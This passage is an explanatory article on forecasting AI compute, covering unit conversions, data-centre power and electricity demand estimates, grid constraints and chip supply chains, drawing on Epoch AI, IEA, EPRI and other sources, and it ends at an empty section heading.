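# Forecasting AI progress when power, chips, money and construction are uncertain

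## What has to be forecast, and in what units

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved as their developers used more of it. *AI scaling*, an overview of the evidence by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, reports that more compute, power and data have "consistently led to better performance". Epoch AI, whose databases supply many of the public figures on the subject, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

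That link is one reason why forecasters start from compute. The other is that compute is easier to track than improvements in methods. A forecast of AI progress has to allow for those too, but nobody can count the ideas that researchers will have in 2028. For compute, chip makers report revenue, builders apply for permits, and satellite photographs show how many cooling units stand beside a data centre. Large sites also take a year or more to build, so some of the sites that will provide compute in 2028 are already being cleared or built.

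An AI company, or a cloud company that rents computers to it, raises money and spends most of it on specialised chips. The chips go into data centres, which are large buildings full of servers with their own cooling and electrical equipment. The data centres need electricity, from the grid or from generators on the site. Each step is measured in its own unit, so a forecaster who starts from dollars or gigawatts has to make several conversions before predicting anything about AI.

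### Operations and chips

The smallest unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, is measured in total FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second.

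Chips vary widely in speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. To add them up, analysts convert each one to a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers (a compact, low-precision format) by the H100's, which is 1.979×10¹⁵. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

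FLOP measure the total computation in a training run, while H100-equivalents measure how fast a group of chips can compute. A million H100-equivalents running at their theoretical peak would perform 5×10²⁶ FLOP in just under three days. Real runs take much longer because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A known weakness of H100-equivalents is that they are based on chips' specification sheets. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that world compute, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had grown 4.6-fold. The chips had improved in ways that matter for agents but that peak operations per second do not measure. A forecast in H100-equivalents can therefore be right about the hardware but understate how much work it does.

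Developers use compute for training the final model, for the research experiments that lead up to it, including dead ends, and for inference, which is running finished models for users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes final training. Ostrovsky estimates that final training runs used less than 25% of research and development compute at OpenAI and at each of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that held for OpenAI in 2025, less than about an eighth of its total compute went into final training. A forecaster therefore can't work out the size of a company's next model from its total compute alone.

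### Power and money

Analysts quote a data centre's power either as IT power, which is what the computers alone can draw, or as facility power, which is what the whole site can draw, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 to get facility power for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most other owners. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026 had a total of 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power.

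Both are capacities, and average consumption at such sites is typically 60–80% of capacity because machines stand idle or go down for maintenance. Epoch AI often infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that its capacity estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time.

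A site with one gigawatt of IT power illustrates the whole chain. Suppose the owner fills it with B200s, a more recent Nvidia chip. Each has a rated power of 1,200 watts, and its share of the server, the network and other IT equipment brings that to about 2,090 watts. The site then holds some 480,000 chips. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the site has 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the $37,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, the chips alone cost about $18 billion. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networks together cost $26 billion per gigawatt, and land, buildings and utility works add $12 billion, for a total of $38 billion. At a hyperscaler's ratio of total power to IT power, the site needs 1.2 GW from the grid or its own generators.

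Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, is the largest that Epoch AI lists. It has an estimated 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which is also about 1.2 million per gigawatt. The site is a useful check because SpaceXAI, unlike most owners, has disclosed the types and numbers of chips there.

### How much power goes with one H100-equivalent

The same conversion can be applied to AI chips worldwide. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that running all AI chips sold by then would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. That is about 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent.

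Epoch AI calculated the 30 GW, which nobody has metered, by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then multiplying the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and losses. The chips therefore account for about 12 GW, or 600 watts per H100-equivalent. Much of the uncertainty is in the multiplier. Elsewhere Epoch AI describes the overhead as roughly a doubling, which would give 24 GW, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The difference is mostly due to the type of site. With the overheads used for individual data centres, an efficient hyperscaler site comes to about 2.1 times chip power, and a typical site of another owner to about 2.4.

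Not all of those chips were running, because new chips wait to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts operating compute at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents if the wait is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that is 18 to 24 GW of capacity in service, so 30 GW is well above what AI was consuming that winter.

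The ratio falls over time because newer chips do more operations per watt. The figures below come from Epoch AI's chip sales data and cover only the chips, not overheads.

| Chip | Rated power (watts) | H100-equivalents per chip | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 | 0.32 | about 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 | 2.53 | about 475 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 | 2.53 | about 555 |
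| Google TPUv7 | 960 | 2.33 | about 410 |

The decline is uneven. The B300 is newer than the B200 but has the same 8-bit speed and a higher rated power, so it looks less efficient by this measure. Over the long run, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a forecaster who still used the 2025 figure of 1.5 kilowatts three years later would overstate the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of about 2.7.

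Sites with different chips can also differ in compute per watt at a single date. New Carlisle, the Indiana campus where Amazon runs its own Trainium chips for Anthropic, has about a quarter more IT power than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but about a fifth less compute.

### Why published growth rates differ

Growth rates for "AI compute" range from about 2.5 to 5 times a year, even among figures from the same institute. Most of the disagreement disappears when each figure is labeled with the quantity it measures.

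| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| New chips sold per quarter, worldwide | 2.5× | 9 months |
| All chips sold to date, worldwide | 2.6× | just under 9 months |
| Largest single site, by compute | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Largest single site, by IT power | 2.3× | 10 months |
| OpenAI's compute, 2023–2025 | about 4× | 6 months |
| Compute in leading training runs | about 5× | about 5 months |

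New chips are a flow, and the installed total is a stock. If the flow grows at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. If the flow used to grow faster, the stock's growth rate takes a few years to settle. This applies now because the flow's growth has slowed. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

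A small example shows how the stock's growth rate settles toward the growth rate of yearly additions. Suppose chip makers add 1 unit of compute in the first year to the 0.2 left from earlier years of sixfold growth. If additions then grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, to 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6, the stock at the end of each year is 1.2, 3.7, 9.95 and 25.6. Its yearly growth factor is 3.1, then 2.7, then 2.6. The real figures are similar. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock tripled during 2025, and the later twelve-month figure is 2.6.

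The stock of AI compute is growing 2.6 times a year, so over 60% of all the AI compute ever sold is less than a year old. If sales held level from now on, the stock would still rise by about 60% in the next year and almost 40% in the year after. A slowdown in the growth of chip sales would therefore take a while to show in the amount of compute available.

Even the original source of a figure can label it misleadingly. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total available computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, but it got that number by fitting a line to quarterly sales, which are a flow rather than a total, and the data included the surge of 2023. The newer figure of 2.5 describes the same kind of quantity over a later period. It is hard to say whether growth is still slowing, because the signs of it in the data are not statistically significant and the figures did not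 yet include sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

At the largest site, compute grows faster than power because efficiency improves. Compute doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3 times a year, while power doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3 times a year. The ratio is 1.4, which matches the 40% annual gain in operations per watt. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI estimates most sites' compute from their power and the efficiency of the chips they most likely use.

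The largest site can grow faster than the world total for as long as owners keep concentrating more of their chips in one place. But the estimate that the largest site grows 3.3 times a year is uncertain. It rests on ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates at random within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1, a range that includes the world total's 2.5. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an older dataset, found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, with 1.6 times more chips a year and 1.6 times more performance per chip. The record also rises in jumps. Epoch AI expects no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027, and then expects two sites of around 3.5 million H100-equivalents within a couple of months.

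A site's capacity differs from the compute available to a developer or used in a training run, because a developer can use several sites and one site can serve many jobs at once. Anthropic, for example, rents space at several sites that Amazon and SpaceXAI own. OpenAI's total power capacity rose less than tenfold in two years, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI converts this to a rise of about 17-fold in computing capacity, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI could grow faster than the world total because it started with a small share of it, so its growth rate is a poor guide to the world's.

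### Feasible, paid for, built on time

All of these rates describe the past. Extending them forward takes for granted the answers to three separate questions, which forecasts often run together.

One forecast is of what is technically feasible, meaning how many chips factories could make and how much power suppliers could deliver if money were no obstacle. A feasibility argument can remove an objection without showing that anything will happen. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, while a leading training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. Developers could get round this by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable. That would solve the engineering problem, but it would still be unclear whether anyone would want to pay for a 10 GW run.

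What investors and customers will pay for depends on the returns they expect. AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly afterwards. Lenders could reach their limit in a year when factories and power stations still have spare capacity.

Another quantity to forecast is how much builders will finish by a given date. Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies data centres, expects half of the proposed sites above 100 MW to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned power. Its report, *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), therefore concludes that 25% of the planned power will see active use. That figure leaves out the power used by sites that open below their planned size. If those sites reached half their planned power on average, the share would be nearer 38%. Epoch AI counts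 a planned site only once construction has begun, so its total is smaller and more reliable than a sum of announcements, though it still expects delays at these sites more often than early finishes.

Delays matter more here than in most industries because total compute grows so fast. If world compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, a forecast for the end of 2028 that is right about chips, power and money but assumes everything opens a year earlier than it does will be too high by a factor of 2.6.

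## Estimating how much electricity AI will need and can get

Forecasters estimate AI's electricity demand by counting chips, extending past growth, or adding up what utilities expect to supply. They give some results in gigawatts of capacity and others in terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy used over a period, usually a year. A constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

### Counting chips

The chip count multiplies five numbers:

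Electricity per year = number of chips × rated power per chip × overhead × utilisation × 8,760 hours

Overhead is the power of the whole site divided by that of its AI chips, and utilisation is the site's average draw as a share of its capacity. The first three terms give the 30 GW that Epoch AI calculated for all chips sold by the end of 2025. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) assumes 70% utilisation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which is funded largely by utilities, wrote that white paper with Epoch AI. At 70%, the 30 GW becomes an average draw of 21 GW, or 184 TWh a year. Because chips start running some months after they are sold, this is closer to what AI used in 2026 than in 2025.

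Utilisation is uncertain. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) uses 50% for an ordinary hyperscale site and 80% for one that trains AI. Those two values would give 131 and 210 TWh for the same chips.

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, gives a higher estimate. It expects "AI-optimized" servers to use 175 TWh in 2026 before cooling. Adding a proportional share of cooling and other infrastructure would bring that to about 267 TWh, but the 30 GW could use only 263 TWh even at 100% utilisation. Gartner must therefore be counting more machines, or expecting more of the chips sold in 2026 to be running by the end of the year.

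The same formula can forecast power demand from assumed growth rates. If the stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold each year and chips keep doing 40% more work per watt each year, power demand grows by a factor of 2.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.86, each year. The chips sold by the end of 2027 would then need about 104 GW.

The method misses some of the equipment AI uses. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI agents also use ordinary processors, memory and storage, often in other buildings. A fixed overhead multiplier won't account for this equipment properly if the mix of work changes.

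### Extending past growth

A forecaster can project electricity use without counting chips by extending a growth rate, but choosing which rate to extend is difficult. According to the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, electricity use rose by 17% in 2025 across all data centres and by 50% at those focused on AI.

A forecast of AI power capacity depends as much on its starting figure as on its growth rate. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide and growth of 64% a year, which gives 120 GW by 2030. A year of that growth gives only about 16 GW, but Epoch AI later counted 30 GW at the end of 2025. Even though not all of those chips were running, the starting figure was much too low, and that error carries into every later year. The think tank RAND started from about 21 GW in 2025. Its extrapolation,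 quoted in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, reaches 68 GW by 2027 and as much as 327 GW by 2030.

A bad starting figure also spoiled the best-known forecast of this kind. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would need half of US electricity within a decade or two. Mills estimated that they already used about 13%, but researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted the equipment and estimated about 3%. The forecast therefore started about four times too high, and it assumed that electricity use would grow with the digital economy.

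Demand for computing grew rapidly through the 2010s, but data centres' electricity use rose far more slowly. Mytton recounts how companies moved work from their own server rooms to large cloud sites, ran several jobs on each machine and wasted less power on cooling. In 2018, data centres used 1.9% of US electricity, not counting computers in homes and offices.

The warning about starting figures applies to AI too, as the 10 GW shows. The reassurance about efficiency applies less well, because AI developers already use efficient sites. Moving to the cloud can nearly halve the consumption of an old server room that uses as much power for cooling and losses as for computing, but a site where these add only 20% to the computing power can save at most a sixth by eliminating them. Better chips and software will keep helping, but they have not held consumption down so far. Data centres had reached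 4.4% of US electricity use by 2023. The IEA reports that AI-focused data centres used half as much again in 2025, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Users moved on to video, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short text answer.

Mytton still distrusts the highest forecasts because he expects the incentive to save energy to eventually limit growth in electricity use. That may be right in the long run, but a forecast for 2030 also requires an estimate of when this will happen, which his argument doesn't include.

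### Adding up what utilities expect

Utilities have to plan power lines and generation years ahead, so they forecast large new loads from the requests that developers file. Analysts can add up those forecasts or work directly from lists of projects. EPRI's 2026 scenarios for the US start with existing and announced data centres, then apply assumptions about how many will be finished and how heavily they will be used. The result shows where developers want power, which helps with grid planning, but it is a noisy measure of future consumption because an announcement is only "a claim on power", as Mytton puts it.

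The noise comes partly from developers filing the same project more than once. A developer who wants one 1 GW site can't know which utility could serve it first, and may wait years for an answer. Filing a request costs little compared with a year's delay, so it makes sense to apply in several places and drop the other requests once one is granted. A place in the queue also has resale value, which attracts applicants who may never build anything.

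Suppose the developer applies to four utilities and each judges the request 50% likely to go ahead. Together they will forecast 2 GW of demand for a project that will need at most 1 GW. No utility has made an obvious mistake, because none can see the other three requests. The IEA notes that developers who do build add to the excess by requesting a larger connection than they need at first.

The consulting firm Capgemini surveyed more than 600 electricity executives in 2026. According to IANS's *AI-driven data centres make power demand prediction harder* (2026), 67% of them said that "phantom" requests for power had made demand harder to predict, and the survey put the share of requests that never materialise at 19%. Uptime Institute expects a larger shortfall, with only a quarter of the power planned for giant sites seeing active use. The first figure is a share of requests and the second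 a share of gigawatts, but a planner who subtracted only 19% would probably still overestimate demand.

Utilities have begun to require financial commitments from developers who request power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip and data-centre industries, reports that developers often have to post deposits or letters of credit, or sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for power even if they don't use it. A forecast based on requests backed by such commitments should be more reliable than one based on applications alone.

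Inflated forecasts can cost customers money even if nobody builds the data centres. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Ostrovsky reports that some observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts more than actual load. Texas, where pricing depends less on forecasts, had a much smaller increase.

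Chip supply offers a check that doesn't depend on what developers tell utilities, because every AI data centre needs chips and few companies make them. At the growth rates above, the chips sold worldwide in 2026 and 2027 would need about 74 GW. EPRI assumed that half of AI capacity is in the US, while the US share of the systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* was about 75%. At those shares, the chips installed in the US would need 37 to 55 GW. If utilities' forecasts of new AI load by the end of 2027 total more than that, some of the sites will have no chips.

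The check works only on the total, so it can't show which utility is wrong. It is also weaker for 2030, because chip makers could have built more factories by then. The forecaster first has to subtract ordinary data centres, which need power but few AI chips.

### Comparing the published estimates

The table sets the main estimates side by side. Mytton collected the US figures for all data centres.

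| Forecaster | What the figure covers | Recent figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | All data centres, world, energy used | 565 TWh (2026) | over 1,200 TWh (2030) |
| Gartner | All data centres, world, peak capacity | 132 GW (2026) | 290 GW (2030) |
| IEA | All data centres, world, energy used | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (2030) |
| IEA | All data centres, US, energy used | 183 TWh (2024) | 426 TWh (2030) |
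| LBNL | All data centres, US, energy used | 176 TWh (2023) | 325–580 TWh (2028) |
| EPRI, 2026 scenarios | All data centres, US, energy used | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 383–793 TWh (2030) |
| EPRI with Epoch AI, 2025 | AI only, US, peak capacity | 5 GW (2025) | over 50 GW (2030) |
| RAND | AI only, world, peak capacity | 21 GW (2025) | up to 327 GW (2030) |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the second column. Gartner's gigawatts measure peak capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) explains, while the IEA's 950 TWh is equivalent to an average draw of 108 GW. Gartner's 290 GW is almost three times that average, but its energy forecast for 2030 is only about a quarter above the IEA's. Gartner's 132 GW for 2026 would use 1,156 TWh at full power all year, and Gartner expects 565 TWh, which implies a utilisation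 of 49%. Multiplying Gartner's gigawatts by the 70% utilisation that EPRI uses for AI would overstate Gartner's energy forecast by more than 40%.

The remaining gap between the two forecasts is real. In November 2025 Gartner (2025) expected 980 TWh in 2030, and seven months later it had raised that forecast by more than a fifth without changing its figure for 2025. The IEA's base case hardly changed, going from 945 TWh in *Energy demand from AI* (2025) to 950 TWh a year later. The agency saw investment booming but judged that shortages of equipment, chips and grid connections had made the faster near-term scenarios less likely.

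The three forecasters' US figures for 2023 and 2024 agree closely. Their later ranges differ partly because they use different methods. LBNL works from equipment shipments, the IEA extends that approach to the world, and EPRI starts from construction projects.

Forecasts differ much more for AI alone than for all data centres. EPRI's white paper cites the IEA for an AI share of about 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024, or roughly 62 TWh. Growth of 50% in 2025 brings that to 93 TWh, and the IEA expects AI-focused sites to triple their use by 2030, to about 280 TWh. At 70% utilisation, that is only 46 GW of capacity, while the chips sold by the end of 2025 already needed 30 GW. RAND's figure of 327 GW is seven times as high, whereas the two energy forecasts for all data centres differ by a factor of about 1.3. Some of the gap must come from the IEA's "AI-focused" category, which leaves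 out AI chips in mixed sites, but the two capacity figures still can't both be right.

### The largest training runs

Grid planners also need to know how much power one customer might want in one place. The largest individual training runs drew 100 to 150 MW at the time of the August 2025 study by EPRI and Epoch AI. The study projected that the largest runs would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

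Its model has three drivers:

Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in duration)

Longer training runs need less power because fewer chips can do the same work over more days. If compute grows 4 times a year, efficiency improves by 40% each year and runs get 26% longer each year, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.27 times a year. This is close to EPRI's figure of 2.2 for the period since 2018.

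For the years to 2030, the study assumed that compute would grow 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, and that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year. The lower efficiency figure is the average of two historical trends for chips. The higher one adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which could bring a one-time doubling of work per watt. The study assumed that training runs would lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because many already lasted about 100 days, and a run longer than 14 or 15 months would achieve less than one that started later with better chips and methods and finished on the same day.

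The researchers then drew growth rates at random from these ranges many times. The central result was growth of 2.6 times a year, and 80% of results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. In a little under five years, 100 MW would grow to roughly 4 GW at the 2.2 rate and 16 GW at the 2.9 rate.

The forecast is faster than the historical trend mainly because of its assumption about run duration, which is also its weak point. If developers can't lengthen their runs, they might buy bigger clusters to keep compute growing at the old rate, as the forecast assumes. But they might instead accept slower growth in compute, which would keep power nearer the old trend and the bottom of the range. The study acknowledges this problem. It also left out limits on supply, and Epoch AI cautioned that the upper end might not be feasible by 2030.

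*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW, based on the growth of past large clusters. That is within the range, but Epoch AI researchers worked on both projects, so it isn't independent support. Construction has kept pace so far. Colossus 2, at 1.2 GW of IT power in late 2026, could already host a training run of the size forecast for 2028 if its owner used the whole site for one model.

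Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen US sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. Its 3.7 million processors could perform 5×10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Spreading a run over many sites helps with local power shortages but doesn't reduce the total power needed.

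### Does power set the limit?

Many analysts think that electricity is the binding constraint on AI in the US. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes this as its premise. The investor and writer Rui Ma toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). Ma writes that the US, by contrast, is short of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company is short of power rather than AI chips.

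*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) collects the evidence for this view. The insurance broker Howden calculates that power supplied to US data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity by 2%. An executive at the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss their timelines. In November 2026, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

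Howden's comparison of 19% yearly growth in data centres with 2% in US grid capacity is less alarming than it sounds, because the percentages apply to very different amounts. Data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth adds just under 1% of the grid's capacity a year, about half of what the grid was adding. If both rates held, by around 2030 data centres would need more new capacity each year than the whole grid adds. That would happen sooner if AI pushed data centre growth above 19%, and other customers also want some of the new capacity. The figures therefore point to a problem several years away, but they don't explain why developers were already struggling to get power in 2025.

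This is mostly because of timing. A grid can have enough generation in total while a particular substation has no spare capacity, and new lines and equipment take years to build and install.

Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain make the opposing case in Epoch AI's December 2025 article "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky's economic reason is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

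At the site with 1 GW of IT power from the previous section, electricity costs much less than the servers and networks. The site draws up to 1.2 GW and, at 70% utilisation, uses 7.4 TWh a year, which costs about $740 million at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The servers and networks cost $26 billion, or $5.2 billion a year if the owner writes them off over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined annual cost by about an eighth. Leaving the servers idle for two months would cost the owner more than paying double for electricity for a year.

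xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into service in 122 days. According to SemiAnalysis, leading developers are planning sites of more than 5 GW in Texas with their own generation. Solar power can also grow quickly. Peak solar output on the Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, expect data centres to need more power than the grid can generate and carry, but they do not conclude that this demand will go unmet. They expect suppliers who can deliver power quickly or off the grid to earn a premium.

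Each of these substitutes has limits that more spending can remove only slowly. Solar output peaks at midday, and as Texas built more solar, midday power lost value relative to power in the most expensive hour. Most batteries run down after a few hours. A site that generates its own power from gas needs spare turbines for breakdowns and surges. The IEA puts this excess at 30% to 70%, so a 1.2 GW site would need roughly 1.6 to 2 GW of generators. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that going off the grid is necessarily faster. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects it tracks in the US had started clearing land or building. Astrid Atkinson, who used to work on reliability at Google, told Volts that these sites also risk volatile gas prices and interrupted deliveries.

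The cost argument is convincing that companies will pay for power, but weaker on when they will get it, because a high bid can move one buyer up the queue for turbines without increasing how many turbines are made. For a forecast, power therefore acts more like a delay than a fixed limit.

### Using the grid's spare hours

Data centres could shorten that delay by using less power when the grid is busiest. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings of the year, so many plants are partly idle at other times. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take 76 GW of new load if the new customers cut back at those peaks by enough to lower their annual consumption by 0.25%. A cut of 0.5% would make room for nearly 100 GW, and Mother Jones (2025) reports that each interruption would last less than three hours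 on average.

Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW. Demand peaks at that level and exceeds 95 GW for only 40 hours a year, by 2.5 GW on average. A new data centre that draws a constant 5 GW could run at full power outside those 40 hours. During them, it would have to cut its power use by half on average, or 100 gigawatt-hours in total. That is 0.23% of the 43,800 gigawatt-hours it would otherwise use in the year.

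Accepting the cuts would cost owners far less than waiting another year for a connection, even though they want to run their expensive chips all the time. On the figures above, 0.25% of a year's write-off on a 1 GW site is about $13 million. Owners could also use batteries to keep running through some of the cuts. The IEA thinks data centres could install 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030, partly to smooth the sudden swings in load that AI causes.

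Other objections are harder to answer. Ostrovsky remarks that if flexibility were easy, data centres would already be doing it. The Duke estimate compares demand with generating capacity across large regions and does not test whether local lines and substations could carry the extra load. The average cutback would last under three hours, but a heatwave can bring several long peaks in a row and drain the batteries. The utility also has to be sure that the customer will cut back, which takes contracts and controls that most grids lack. Regulators have started on this. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* lists a federal approval for "non-firm" service, which the operator may interrupt, to large customers in a central US grid region.

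Ostrovsky's extrapolation puts US AI data centres at 100 GW by 2030. If half the chips sold by the end of 2025 are in the US, they account for 15 GW of that, leaving 85 GW to be added. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation for data centres by 2030, mostly in the US, so the grid would have to supply roughly another 58 to 70 GW. The 76 GW of spare grid capacity in the Duke estimate would cover this without new power stations, but only if AI used nearly all of it and local power lines could carry the load.

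New generation will help meet demand. US capacity is about 1,300 GW, so 2% growth adds about 26 GW a year, although part of that is solar and wind that can't run on demand, and other customers will want a share. 100 GW therefore looks achievable, though with many individual sites running late. RAND's upper figure of 327 GW looks harder to meet. Half of it would require the US grid to supply more than 120 GW for AI even after counting on-site gas, well beyond what the Duke team thought flexible customers could draw from existing plants.

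## Estimating how many AI chips can be made

New power stations add no compute unless there are chips for them to run. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the tightest one in 2026. It notes that renting an H100 chip cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although old chips normally get cheaper. That shows compute is scarce, but a shortage of powered buildings would push up rental prices too. More direct evidence of a chip shortage is that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips.

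An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with stacks of memory. A shortage of either part, or of the factory capacity to join them, limits the number of finished chips. A forecaster can estimate the supply of each input, work out how many chips it would allow, and take the lowest number.

### From lithography machines to servers

Chip makers print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. ASML's quarterly sales figures give an early sign of how much factory capacity is coming. For a forecast one or two years ahead, the machines already installed matter more, and factories have some freedom to reassign them between processes. TSMC's 5, 4 and 3 nanometre (nm) processes share 85–90% of their tools, according to *When Do More AI Chips for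 China Mean Fewer* (2026) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. A smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits.

The machines print logic dies on wafers, which are discs of silicon 30 cm across. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced dies. It publishes revenue for each process but not wafer counts, so Epoch AI estimates the counts by dividing that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3 nm revenue was $8.01 billion, which at $20,000 a wafer comes to about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000.

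Clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, limit expansion because they take years to build. Until recently, AI companies could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. The four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used only about 10% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. But most AI chips are now moving to 3 nm, and SemiAnalysis estimates, as quoted by IFP, that AI will take 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That increase in share raises AI's supply by 43%, but taking all the remaining output would add only another 16%, so after 2027 the number of wafers for AI can't grow much faster than TSMC's factories do.

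Advanced packaging then joins the dies to their memory. Nearly all leading AI chips use a TSMC process called CoWoS, which mounts the parts on another silicon wafer with very dense wiring. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity either, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. These are 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. Capacity was about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Packaging was probably the binding constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98–99% of capacity. Their share fell to about 85% as TSMC added more.

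As packaging became less scarce, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer. HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large volumes. These companies sometimes disclose their HBM revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue by each company's market share to estimate the size of the whole market, which came to $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The four designers bought about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The 97% figure is unreliable because Epoch AI assigned much of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter, but the share for the whole of 2025 was still about 90%.

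Finished chips go into servers, which Nvidia sells ready-made and companies such as Dell and Supermicro also assemble. Shortages at this step are most likely in the servers' other parts. CNAS expects ordinary processors to run short as AI agents take on tasks that depend on them, such as web browsing. Epoch AI's model covers components only up to the chip, so a forecaster who uses it alone would miss such a shortage.

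### Turning factory capacity into compute

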